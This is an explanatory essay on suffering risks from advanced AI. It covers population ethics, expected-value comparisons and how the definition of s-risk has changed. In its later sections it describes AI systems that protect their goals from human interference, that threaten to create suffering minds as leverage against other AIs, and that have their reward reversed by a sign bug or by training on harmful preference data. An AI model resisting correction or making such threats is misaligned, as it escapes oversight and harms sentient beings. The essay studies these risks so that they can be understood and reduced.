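# Suffering risks from AI and the repugnant conclusion: why priorities about future suffering are hard to apply

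## What it takes to compare two possible futures

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause a cosmically significant amount of suffering. Advanced artificial intelligence is the most discussed possible cause. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with outcomes that differ in how many people live and how well they live. Its best-known problem is the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent lives.

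Suppose a foundation has a fixed sum to spend on the long-run future. It can try to make human survival more likely, for instance by preparing for pandemics, or try to make a terrible future less likely if humans do survive. To choose, it needs estimates of the probabilities. It also has to know how an empty future compares with a crowded and miserable one, and how both compare with a crowded and happy one.

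In *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) describes the same choice as one between "Surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction, and "Flourishing", which means improving the future that follows if we avoid them. Reducing s-risks falls under Flourishing, and MacAskill allows that it might be the top priority on some values. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving future would be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as it could be, with survival left at 80%, would gain 72%. A companion paper, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), states that this arithmetic assumes extinction has zero value and a surviving future has positive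 expected value, so that raising the chance of survival is an improvement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) compares work against extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few tickets are utopias, others mix great happiness with serious suffering, and some contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Most of the happiness comes from a few unlikely tickets, so the median future is less likely to be good. The essay accepts that, averaged over all the tickets, happiness exceeds suffering if equal amounts count equally. Someone who gives suffering more weight may still do better to work on preventing the bad futures than on preventing extinction.

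A project can affect both whether humanity survives and how good its future is. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that work on global stability plausibly helps with both, while disaster shelters may help humanity survive but lead to a worse future if the society that rebuilds has worse values than the present one.

### Measuring lives and ranking populations

In this literature, wellbeing means how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. Philosophers usually assume that differences in wellbeing can be compared on a scale, so that going from +2 to +4 is twice as large an improvement as going from +4 to +5. Zero on this scale is the neutral level, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A life at +8 is well worth living, a life at +1 is barely worth living, and a life at −8 is bad. Although nobody has an instrument that measures wellbeing on this scale, philosophers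 use the numbers to show how a theory is structured.

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of beings live at different levels of wellbeing. Each outcome is a whole history, including everyone who ever lives. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that a theory for fixed populations does not tell us how to rank outcomes with different numbers of people. If the same hundred people exist whatever we do, ranking outcomes by total wellbeing gives the same order as ranking them by average wellbeing. The two rankings can differ only when the number of people changes.

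The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, which is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing. In an example from the introductory article *Population Ethics*, a world of 100 people at level 10 is exactly as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, since both sum to 1,000. On the same view, a hundred lives at +1 are better than ten lives at +8, since they sum to 100 rather than 80. With larger populations, this reasoning leads to the repugnant conclusion.

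That last comparison depends on where the neutral level lies. Suppose we set it one unit too low, and the lives we marked +1 are in fact neither good nor bad. The ten good lives are then at +7 and sum to 70, the hundred modest lives sum to zero, and the ranking reverses. With a fixed population, the ranking could not have changed, because moving the neutral level would have subtracted the same amount from every outcome. Anyone who adds up lives across populations of different sizes therefore needs a defensible view about which lives are worth living, which is harder to reach than a view about which of two lives is better.

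The average view ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, so the ten lives at +8 come out far better. The choice between the total and average views matters greatly for the far future. Greaves and Ord observe that, other things being equal, humanity's continuation and expansion are extremely important on the total view but matter relatively little on the average view.

### Putting probabilities on outcomes

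The foundation can only change how likely different outcomes are. The standard way to compare options under this kind of uncertainty is by expected value, which *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines as the average of the values an option might result in, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has the same expected value as saving ten for certain.

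Existential catastrophes are among the outcomes whose chances matter most. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes cases in which people survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists a nuclear war that permanently leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, and a totalitarian regime that advanced technology makes permanent. Greaves adds that it is controversial whether extinction would be bad at all, partly because the answer depends on population axiology and on how heavily suffering counts against happiness.

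An invented example shows how much this matters. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If it survives, there is a 95% chance of a good future, with ten billion lives at +80, and a 5% chance of a terrible one, with a trillion lives, of which a hundred billion are at −80 and the rest are neutral. Extinction counts as zero, and lives already lived are not counted. For the same price, the foundation can either raise the chance of survival by one percentage point or lower the chance of the terrible future, given survival, by one percentage point.

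On the total view, the good future is worth 0.8 trillion and the terrible one −8 trillion. If we survive, the good future has a probability of 0.95 and the terrible one 0.05, so the expected value of surviving is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.36 trillion. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point therefore adds 3.6 billion. Replacing the terrible future with the good one gains 8.8 trillion, and the foundation's money has a 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, probability of doing this, so its expected gain is about 70 billion.

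| How one ranks the outcomes | Survival from 80% to 81% | Terrible future from 5% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | +3.6 billion | +70.4 billion |
| Total view, with suffering at double weight | −0.4 billion | +134.4 billion |
| Average view | +0.76 | +0.70 |

All three rows use the same probabilities and the same facts about each life, but the average view uses different units from the total view, so values can be compared only within a row. On the total view, preventing the terrible future is about twenty times as valuable as the extra point of survival. If suffering counts double, the extra point of survival is slightly harmful. On the average view, the extra point is slightly more valuable than preventing the terrible future, because the enormous size of the terrible population no longer matters.

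### What is better, what one ought to do, and where to start

Suppose the foundation has settled on a row of that table and knows which option has the better expected outcome. It may still be unsure whether it is permitted to take that option. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish axiological claims, which are about the value of our options, from deontic claims, which are about what we ought to do. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. Others recognise constraints, such as a ban on certain ways of harming people, and prerogatives, such as the freedom to give one's own projects some priority. They need an axiology too, since almost everyone thinks outcomes matter to some degree.

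Andreas Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* argues that there are strong grounds to reject the Stakes Principle, the idea that such limits give way when enough is at stake. Simon Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) gives a case that helps explain the resistance. It seems right to drive a little dangerously to get an injured person to hospital and spare them chronic pain, but wrong to put pedestrians at the same risk to make someone's pleasure more intense. If a policy raised the chances of both a vast happy future and a vast miserable one, the two futures would contain different individuals, so the victims of the miserable one would have borne the risk for other people's benefit and without having agreed to it. Knutsson objects to imposing this gamble, and one could accept his objection while still thinking that the gamble has a better expected outcome than an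 empty world.

In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011) thinks that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering. He still recommends against opposing other people's hopes for it, because so many of them care about it. He recommends working instead to make a spacefaring future good if it happens.

Deciding what to work on first requires still more information. The worst problem in the world might be one that nobody can do anything about, or one that already has all the money it can use. Forethought therefore assesses problems by scale (how much value is at stake), neglectedness (how few resources already go to the problem) and tractability (how much progress further effort would bring). In MacAskill's illustration, the scale of Flourishing is 36 times that of Surviving, but he concludes only that the two have roughly similar priority, mainly because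 it is unclear how tractable work on Flourishing is.

Priorities also depend on which worlds an intervention is likely to save. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a future worth 19% of the best feasible value and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or badly run, with a future worth 1% and a 38% risk. Before any further evidence, the expected value of a surviving future is 10%. If someone then learns that their work averted a catastrophe, the world is very probably the badly run one, and the expected value of the future they saved falls to 1.9%. The numbers are made up, and the correlation between risk and value could run the other way in some cases, but survival work in this example looks about a fifth as valuable as multiplying the reduction in risk by 10% would suggest.

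### How many lives are at stake

*Essays on Longtermism* (2025) defines longtermism broadly, as the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger version, in which the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. Much of the case for longtermism rests on the number of beings who may live in the future.

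If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use imply about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives. Settling the Solar System would raise the figure to 10^27, and settling the Milky Way to 10^36. With digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, the three figures would be 10^18, 10^30 and 10^45, because such minds could live in more environments, travel between stars more easily and turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. These are estimates of how many lives each kind of civilisation could support, not forecasts that any of them will exist. Still, very large possibilities dominate an expected value even when they are unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate and also test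 their argument with the Earthbound figure of 10^14.

It is open to dispute whether digital minds would be conscious, and Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some readers will dismiss the idea as too speculative. If conscious digital minds are possible, their contribution to the future could be extremely good or extremely bad, because they would be easy to copy and have an unfamiliar range of experience.

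Small disagreements in theory have very large practical effects when so many lives are at stake. If there would be 10^24 future lives, each at +1, then on the total view, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as adding ten quadrillion such lives for certain. If the neutral level is two units higher, the same lives are at −1, and the same reduction in risk does an equal amount of harm. A two-unit disagreement about wellbeing would matter little in a choice about one extra child.

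The value of spending the foundation's money on survival work depends on whether the absence of 10^24 happy lives would be a loss, which theorists dispute. Greaves and MacAskill point out that it is much less controversial to improve a future that will contain a large and roughly fixed number of beings whatever we do, since most plausible axiologies count that as good. But preventing terrible futures, the foundation's other option, often changes how many beings exist, so it is not necessarily the safer choice for anyone unsure about population ethics. Knutsson names the ability to create vast numbers of individuals as a basic risk factor for s-risks, and a project that stops someone from creating 10^25 suffering minds makes the future population smaller as well as less miserable. If those minds would have worked to support an even larger number of happy lives, the foundation cannot tell whether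 the project improves the future until it has a way of ranking populations of different sizes.

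## What counts as a suffering risk

People worried about astronomical future suffering before anyone had defined it. In his essay on space colonisation, first written in 2011, Tomasik estimated a chance of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents, but he set no threshold at which future suffering becomes astronomical. His estimate covers only total suffering. He adds in a footnote that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people think this makes up for the suffering.

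In *S-risks*, an introductory talk, Daniel (2017) added the threshold that the suffering must be severe and cosmic in scale, far greater than all the suffering in Earth's history so far. Daniel opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a technician speeds up time for an uploaded human mind, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Her suffering is severe, but she is one person, so the story does not depict an s-risk. It would if an enormous population of uploads suffered the same way.

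This threshold depends on whose past suffering we count. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* uses the same definition and warns that not every dystopia meets it, since the suffering must be astronomical in scale, as it might be if it spread to other planets. But MichaelA's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) includes a stable world dictatorship that keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations. With ten billion people in each of a thousand generations, such a regime would have ten trillion victims. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reports that by 2020 the world was killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat. At that rate, it would kill ten trillion in under 150 years. The dictatorship would therefore probably pass the threshold for someone who counts only human suffering,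 but probably not for someone who also counts the suffering of farmed animals, and of wild animals over hundreds of millions of years.

### Why the definition changed

A large enough civilisation can pass Daniel's threshold even if life is wonderful for almost everyone in it. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. They call the risk of this event an s-risk, even though there would be ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one.

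This example drew an objection in 2018, when the Effective Altruism Foundation launched a fund to address "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI. A reader commented on the foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* that Althaus and Gloor's future would be "a pretty amazing outcome" and asked whether the fund regarded human extinction as benign by comparison. One of the fund's managers admitted personally holding that view but said it would not affect grants, because the fund wanted to avoid projects that were slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. The foundation changed the fund's mission to addressing "the worst s-risks". It was also considering a narrower definition that would cover only the few percent of scenarios that account for most of the suffering we should expect.

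In December 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk still gave the older definition, with a note that it might change. Its revised version defines an s-risk as a risk of an event that brings about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. In a 2022 comment on MichaelA's post, Gloor, who had by then left the Center, gave two reasons for the change. Under the older definition, a "galaxy-wide utopia where people still suffer headaches every now and then" might be an s-risk, and readers took this to imply that someone ought to prevent the whole utopia. Gloor also worried that s-risks in general would seem unimportant if the term covered problems that even people strongly focused on suffering would not prioritise.

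Expected future suffering is the average of the possible amounts of future suffering, weighted by their probabilities. The Center counts only "action-relevant" suffering towards it, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over.

The same event can count as a suffering risk under one definition but not the other. Suppose a civilisation spreads wildlife to a thousand planets and leaves the animals to predation and disease. DiGiovanni expects that each planet would, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's whole evolutionary history, which puts the total well above Daniel's threshold. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a future with a trillion times as much suffering as Earth's history. That possibility adds ten billion Earth histories to the expected total. The thousand planets would add only a ten-millionth of that, so they would hardly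 be significant under the revised definition.

But if people expected very little future suffering, a much smaller event would be significant relative to the total. The Center explains what it means by "significant" but not by "cosmically", so it is unclear whether an event must also exceed some fixed size.

### How s-risks relate to existential risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested comparing risks by scope and severity. Scope is how many individuals a bad outcome would affect, from one person to everyone alive and all future generations. Severity is how bad it would be for each of them. In Daniel's account, a fatal car crash is severe but has a tiny scope. Lifelong torture is arguably more severe than death, and so is the life of a hen in a battery cage, if it would have been better for her never to have existed. Daniel places s-risks at about the severity of factory farming, with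 a much larger scope.

Human extinction affects all future human generations and removes everything valuable from their future. An s-risk can be worse in both scope and severity, because it threatens sentient life across the universe and creates terrible experiences as well as preventing good ones. Daniel therefore introduces s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk.

Extinction and astronomical suffering can also occur together. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an encyclopedia entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, gives the first four examples below. All four involve a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human intentions. The last two examples below draw on Daniel and MichaelA.

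| Possible future | Do humans survive? | Existential catastrophe? | Suffering on an s-risk scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills all humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills all humans and creates no suffering | No | Yes | No |
| AI keeps humans as pets, limiting their growth without causing immense suffering | Yes | Yes | No |
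| A quarter of the universe is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness | Yes | Depends on one's moral view | Yes |
| A pandemic kills ten million people and civilisation recovers | Yes | No | No |

Because of the fifth future, s-risks are not simply a subclass of existential risks. People disagree about what it would mean for humanity to fulfil its potential, and someone who thinks the happiness in that future outweighs the suffering could regard it as a success. Althaus and Gloor likewise deny that their 10^25 unhappy beings amount to an existential risk, except perhaps in the weak sense that the future would have been even better if those beings had been happy too. But MichaelA notes that, on a view that gives suffering enough weight, any future that fails to eliminate nearly all suffering might be an existential catastrophe.

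A related term, "hyperexistential risk", means the risk of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. ignoranceprior and colleagues are unsure whether every hyperexistential risk is an s-risk, but argue that all s-risks are hyperexistential, because a universe full of severe suffering would probably be worse than death. That argument works for the second row of the table. In the fifth row, the victims may well have fates worse than death, but the future as a whole need not be worse than extinction. Whether the term fits depends on whether it describes the victims' lives or the whole outcome.

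### Hard cases

It is hard to tell whether Althaus and Gloor's example of 10^25 unhappy beings meets the revised definition, although the Center kept the example. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future with 10^33 suffering beings, the expected number is at least 10^30, and 10^25 more would add a hundred-thousandth of that. But if the future is otherwise likely to contain almost no suffering, 10^25 unhappy beings could account for most of the suffering in it.

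Daniel's definition excludes a universe in which every experience is slightly unpleasant, because the suffering is not severe. The Center's wording does not require severe suffering, so enough slight unpleasantness could be an s-risk. Such a universe would be hard to call a hyperexistential risk, since few people would think a mildly unhappy life worse than death.

If 10^40 beings are suffering in galaxies that nothing from Earth can ever affect, and we include them in expected future suffering, almost nothing closer to Earth will be significant by comparison. Counting only action-relevant suffering excludes these beings, but it still includes suffering that our descendants could relieve but nobody today can, and suffering unrelated to human activity. MichaelA speculates that if humans could one day help vast numbers of suffering beings elsewhere in the universe, human extinction might be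 a suffering catastrophe, because nobody would come to help them.

People also accept some suffering willingly, for example to climb a mountain or finish a difficult project. DiGiovanni describes s-risks in terms of intense involuntary suffering but does not make this part of the definition. The focus is on involuntary suffering because fewer people would dispute that it is always bad. The case for prioritising s-risks does not depend on whether voluntary suffering counts, although a civilisation of 10^25 people who suffer willingly would be a much less convincing example than one of the same size whose people suffer against their will.

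Measuring events against a forecast produces the most awkward cases. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's post asked what the Center means by comparing an event with expected suffering. It might mean that an event is an s-risk if its occurrence would raise expected suffering well above the present forecast. But if an event is 99.9999999% certain and would cause 1,000 units of suffering, the forecast already includes almost all of those units, and the event's occurrence raises expected suffering by only a millionth of a unit. On this reading, even the worst disasters would not be s-risks if they were almost certain to happen.

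The commenter suggested counting an event as an s-risk if the difference in suffering between a future with it and a future without it is large relative to the forecast. The near-certain disaster then qualifies, but other events can start or stop qualifying because of changes unrelated to them. Suppose a war has a 50% chance of happening and would cause 100 units of suffering, and a separate catastrophe has a 0.01% chance and would cause a million. The forecast is 150 units, 50 from the war and 100 from the catastrophe, so the war's 100 units are significant. If new evidence raises the chance of the catastrophe to 10%, the forecast rises to 100,050 units, and the war's 100 units are only about a thousandth of that. The war is then no longer an s-risk, even though its probability and severity haven't changed.

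This dependence on forecasts may be acceptable in a term meant to pick out priorities, since a worse forecast can change what deserves attention without making any single problem less bad. But it means that two people with different forecasts can disagree about which events are s-risks even if they agree on everything about the events themselves. Greaves finds a similar choice in defining existential catastrophe, either by how things actually turn out or by how a catastrophe changes humanity's prospects. The second kind of definition may have to specify which probabilities to use.

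### Why the label does not settle priorities

Each of these definitions counts suffering without subtracting happiness. Knowing that a future would realise an s-risk is therefore not enough to evaluate it on the total view, which counts both. The label also doesn't specify what to do about the suffering. One of the replies under the fund's announcement points out that if a small part of a utopia's population suffers because of some specific problem, virtually every moral view favours solving that problem in a targeted way. Only views concerned mainly or exclusively with suffering would favour preventing the utopia.

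The definitions also assume that we can compare amounts of suffering, but they include no method for weighing its intensity against the number of beings who suffer. Suppose 10^20 beings endure a lifetime of torture and 10^26 have a mild headache for a day. The second group is a million times larger, so it suffers more in total if a million of these headaches are worse than one lifetime of torture. Some people would say that no number of headaches could be. Requiring the suffering to be severe excludes the headaches, but the same question arises if we compare a month of agony for many beings with a lifetime of it for fewer.

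Suffering is also distinct from the wellbeing of a whole life. If 10^25 people each have one month of terrible illness in an otherwise excellent life, the future contains an immense amount of severe suffering, but perhaps no life below the neutral level. Under a population axiology that adds up whole lives, there would then be no bad lives to count, but someone who counts episodes of suffering could still call the illness an s-risk.

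S-risks are the worst risks in scope and severity, but Daniel warns that this alone doesn't mean we should work on them first. Their probability, tractability and neglectedness matter too. If they were impossible, or if nobody could do anything to prevent them, there would be no point in working on them.

### The argument for giving s-risks priority

The usual argument has three premises: longtermism, a focus on suffering and a focus on worst cases. Both DiGiovanni and Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, set them out.

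Longtermism rests on the moral claim that beings who live later matter as much as beings who live now. It also rests on the empirical claims that later beings will probably be far more numerous and that we can predictably help them. Baumann observes that a larger future also has more people making decisions, which dilutes our influence. Arguably, this exactly cancels out the larger stakes, unless people today are in an unusually good position to shape the future.

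The focus on suffering is the premise that preventing severe suffering should be among our top priorities for the long-term future. It raises both a moral question about how much suffering matters compared with, say, creating happy lives, and an empirical question about how much suffering an extra year of work can prevent compared with the other good it could do. Baumann notes that the premise is entirely moral for someone who thinks nothing can make up for severe suffering. A classical utilitarian, who gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, could accept it on empirical grounds if preventing suffering turned out to be easier than creating happiness.

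The premise can also follow from the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. This view does not imply that suffering matters more than happiness in the lives of people who already exist.

The focus on worst cases rests mainly on an empirical premise. Baumann compares a future with no severe suffering, a future with about as much as today, and a future in which an s-risk has come about. The premise is that the difference in suffering between today's level and the s-risk is so much larger than the difference between today's level and zero that preventing the s-risk matters more, even though it is less likely. If the three futures contain 0, 1 and 1,000,000 units of suffering, moving one percentage point of probability from today's level to zero prevents 0.01 units in expectation. Moving one millionth of the total probability from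 the s-risk to today's level prevents about one unit, a hundred times as much.

DiGiovanni adds a condition missing from the three futures. A fairly small number of causes must account for much of the expected suffering, and people alive now must be able to influence those causes. If suffering instead had countless unrelated causes, there might be no single event that was most important to prevent. DiGiovanni also suggests that if no s-risk occurs, future people may well eliminate familiar kinds of suffering without our help, since they will have better technology and perhaps broader moral concern. Preventing a terrible future that later generations could not reverse would then be more urgent than speeding up progress they would make anyway.

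This premise has a moral element too, because it relies on expected value, and some theorists think it irrational to let very small probabilities of enormous harms dominate a decision. Baumann finds support for a moderate but not exclusive focus on worst cases, partly because it is unclear how much of the expected suffering lies in the very worst futures rather than in average or moderately bad ones. Baumann also accepts moderate versions of the other two premises, and concludes that further work on s-risks is valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

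## How AI could produce suffering on this scale

The case for working on s-risks assumes that a fairly small number of causes would produce much of the suffering, and that people alive now can influence them. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possible causes by mechanism. In an incidental s-risk, someone causes suffering as a side effect of pursuing another goal. In an agential s-risk, someone causes it on purpose. In a natural s-risk, it arises without any powerful agent being involved. Baumann offers the paper's scenarios as informed guesses, and thinks that together they may make up only a small part of the risk, because other causes may be as impossible to foresee now as the atomic bomb was for medieval scholars.

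AI could make several of these mechanisms much more powerful. DiGiovanni points out that software can be copied, so whoever controls a capable AI can expand its work far beyond what human labour allows. An AI with long-term goals would also have a reason to protect them from change, since a successor with different goals would probably do less to achieve them. If the first AI able to defeat its rivals and resist human interference fixed its goals, its treatment of sentient beings might never improve.

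### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming is too small to be an s-risk, but it produces suffering in the same way as an incidental s-risk. Farmers want to produce meat and eggs cheaply, the cheapest methods make the animals miserable, and too few people will pay for more humane ones. DiGiovanni gives slavery as another precedent. Slaveholders mostly wanted labour, and they tolerated the suffering because they gave enslaved people little moral consideration.

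In the digital version, a company, a government or an AI creates digital minds to do an enormous amount of computational work, perhaps to run a civilisation spread over many star systems. Baumann notes that evolution's use of pain suggests negative reward signals may make learning more efficient, and that sufficiently complex learning systems might suffer from them. For this to become an s-risk, the workers must be able to suffer, a painless design must be harder to find or need more resources to run, and whoever is in charge must be unwilling to spend the extra effort or resources. An operator with some concern for the workers' welfare might accept a painless design that used 5% more energy, but an AI with no such concern would reject one that used even 0.001% more.

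Simulations could cause suffering if they are detailed enough to contain sentient beings. Suppose a civilisation wants to know what kinds of aliens it might meet, so that it can avoid a disastrous first encounter. It simulates the evolution of intelligent life on many planets, in enough detail that the simulated animals are sentient. Generations of them starve, fall ill and eat one another. Sparing them would take effort and might make the results less accurate, since hunger and predation help determine which species evolve. An AI might also simulate human minds to predict how people will behave. Baumann adds that violent games could cause suffering if their characters were sentient. None of this suffering would occur if simulations too coarse to contain sentient beings worked equally well.

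An AI that did what its makers wanted could still cause suffering on this scale if they didn't care about digital minds. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's current values could preserve the moral blind spots in those values and even make them permanent.

### Whether digital minds can suffer

The digital workers and simulated animals are victims only if some digital minds can suffer. The agential scenarios with the most victims also depend on this premise, although cruelty to humans and animals does not. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) explains that conscious AI is possible only if consciousness does not depend on what a mind is made of. Biological essentialists, by contrast, hold that only living things can be conscious.

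Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50% probability that someone will have created one by 2050, rising to 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

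In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and found similar long-run forecasts. In May 2024, the researchers' median probability that some AI system already had subjective experience was 1%, rising to 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. People who attend conferences on consciousness were less inclined to think AI could be conscious. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked 247 of them which groups have some conscious members, and 6% selected current AI systems while 39% selected future ones. The question had no option for people who were unsure, so some who didn't select future AI may have been undecided.

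Work published in 2026 has not settled whether AI could be conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model (2026)* combines evidence under several competing views of consciousness and finds that the evidence against consciousness in language models is "not decisive". In July, Anthropic reported an internal structure in its model Claude that makes information available to the rest of the network. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains that this structure resembles the "workspace" that one theory associates with consciousness in the brain. The finding supports machine consciousness only if that theory is right and the resemblance is close enough. Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, rejects the general argument for taking future AI sentience seriously. Crane says the argument assumes the point in dispute, that the right computation is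 enough for a mind, and fails to distinguish simulating a thing from making a copy of it.

A conscious mind need not suffer, so Caviola and Saad also asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to judge the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years later. The typical answer was slightly positive, though 20% of those who answered expected it to be negative. Even if the total were positive, many digital minds could still suffer a great deal. The optimists thought that designers might build minds to be happy, and that happy minds might be more productive. The pessimists expected painful training, monotonous work and no legal protection.

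On the same assumption, the median forecast was that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. That would be an enormous moral change, but it is far below the scale of an s-risk. Respondents also disagreed widely about whether people would create these minds on purpose. If many appeared by accident, their makers might not realise there was anyone to protect. Fernandez and colleagues consider four combinations of whether AIs are conscious and whether society believes they are. They rank this kind of mistake, in which AIs are conscious but society believes they are not, as the worst.

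### Cruelty, revenge and threats

Agential s-risks start with someone who wants others to suffer. Few people do, but DiGiovanni cites evidence that sadism tends to go together with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation. People who enjoy cruelty may therefore be unusually likely to seek power and unusually good at getting it. Past dictators depended on many human helpers and eventually died. AI could do the helpers' work and keep enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely. This would become an s-risk only if a malevolent person gained control of very powerful AI and nobody else was strong enough to stop them.

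Revenge is a more common motive than sadism. Many people think that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even beyond what is needed to deter or reform them. A government with this view could inflict extreme punishments on whole populations, especially if it saw them as hostile groups. If it could also run digital minds, it could punish them for as long as the computers kept running.

An AI might acquire similar motives from its training. In a competitive environment, an agent that always retaliates, even when doing so harms it, can do well because others learn not to provoke it. DiGiovanni suggests that training could favour a preference for harming others, much as evolution did in some humans. An AI might also imitate the vengefulness in human writing.

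Conflict between AIs could lead to deliberate harm even if none of them valued suffering for its own sake. Suppose one AI wants resources controlled by another, which cares about the welfare of sentient beings. The first threatens to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the second hands them over. If the second refuses, the first may carry out the threat so that others will believe its future threats.

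Both AIs would then be worse off than if they had reached an agreement, so they have a strong reason to reach one, but rational parties can still fail to do so. Say the resources are worth 10 units to the first AI, and it would lose 20 by carrying out its threat. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will yield, the threat has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 units, so it makes the threat. But the second AI may have adopted a policy of never yielding, because a reputation for yielding would invite more threats. If the first AI had known this, it would have had nothing to gain from threatening. DiGiovanni argues that the known causes of war between rational human parties, such as misjudging an opponent's resolve, could also operate between AIs.

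This scenario requires at least two AIs powerful enough to threaten each other. The target must also care whether others suffer, or a threat to create suffering would give no leverage over it.

### Near misses

Concern for suffering can also be dangerous in a near miss, where an AI has almost the intended values but makes an error in how it counts suffering. Most goals an AI could have are indifferent to suffering. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which might kill everyone but would have no reason to torment them as an end in itself. In a near miss, suffering already plays a large part in the AI's decisions, so a single error could lead it to try to produce something it was meant to prevent.

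Tomasik gives two examples in an essay on near misses on the website Reducing Suffering. In the first, an AI has a perfect description of human values and instructions to maximise them, but a stray error reverses the sign, so it seeks the worst outcome by human standards. The more accurately people described their values, the worse the result. In the second, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the creatures suffer from severe mental illness. Each of them would suffer much less than the victims of the reversed AI, because this AI is not trying to increase their suffering.

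Tomasik uses made-up numbers to show why even a tiny chance of a reversal might matter. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed one would create all the suffering it could, a million times as much. If trying to build the first kind has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the second, the attempt increases expected suffering. The calculation differs for an AI meant only to create happiness. The default future contains very little of the happiness that is possible, so a reversed AI could remove only a little, while a successful one could add an enormous amount.

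Tomasik regards the reversed sign as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Engineers could guard against it by using error-correcting memory or having independent teams specify the same goal. It is also unclear whether near misses are worse overall than indifferent AIs. The AI that creates mentally ill creatures might still avoid torture, whereas the paperclip maximiser would simulate minds in agony if that helped it make paperclips. A near-miss AI might also have a mistaken concept of sentience and create fewer sentient beings than a successful one would. Much of the case for treating near misses as especially dangerous therefore depends on outcomes close to a complete reversal, which might be very unlikely.

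A reversal of this kind has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers used human judgements to train a language model. The training rewarded text that people would like and penalised straying too far from natural language. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that people would dislike as much as possible.

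Nobody suffered, and the model could only write text. But the episode shows that an ordinary programming mistake can reverse a system's objective without making the system less capable. Most mistakes are less dangerous because they also damage the system's competence.

A system's preferences can also reverse without any mistake in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides (2026)* describes an experiment on a reward model, a system that scores another model's answers during training. Further training on 1,000 pairs of answers, with the harmful answer treated as the better one, also reversed the reward model's preferences in seven other subject areas. The researchers chose harmful data on purpose, so the result is evidence of how far a reversal can spread, but not much evidence of how often one would happen by accident.

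### Narrow training and broad malice

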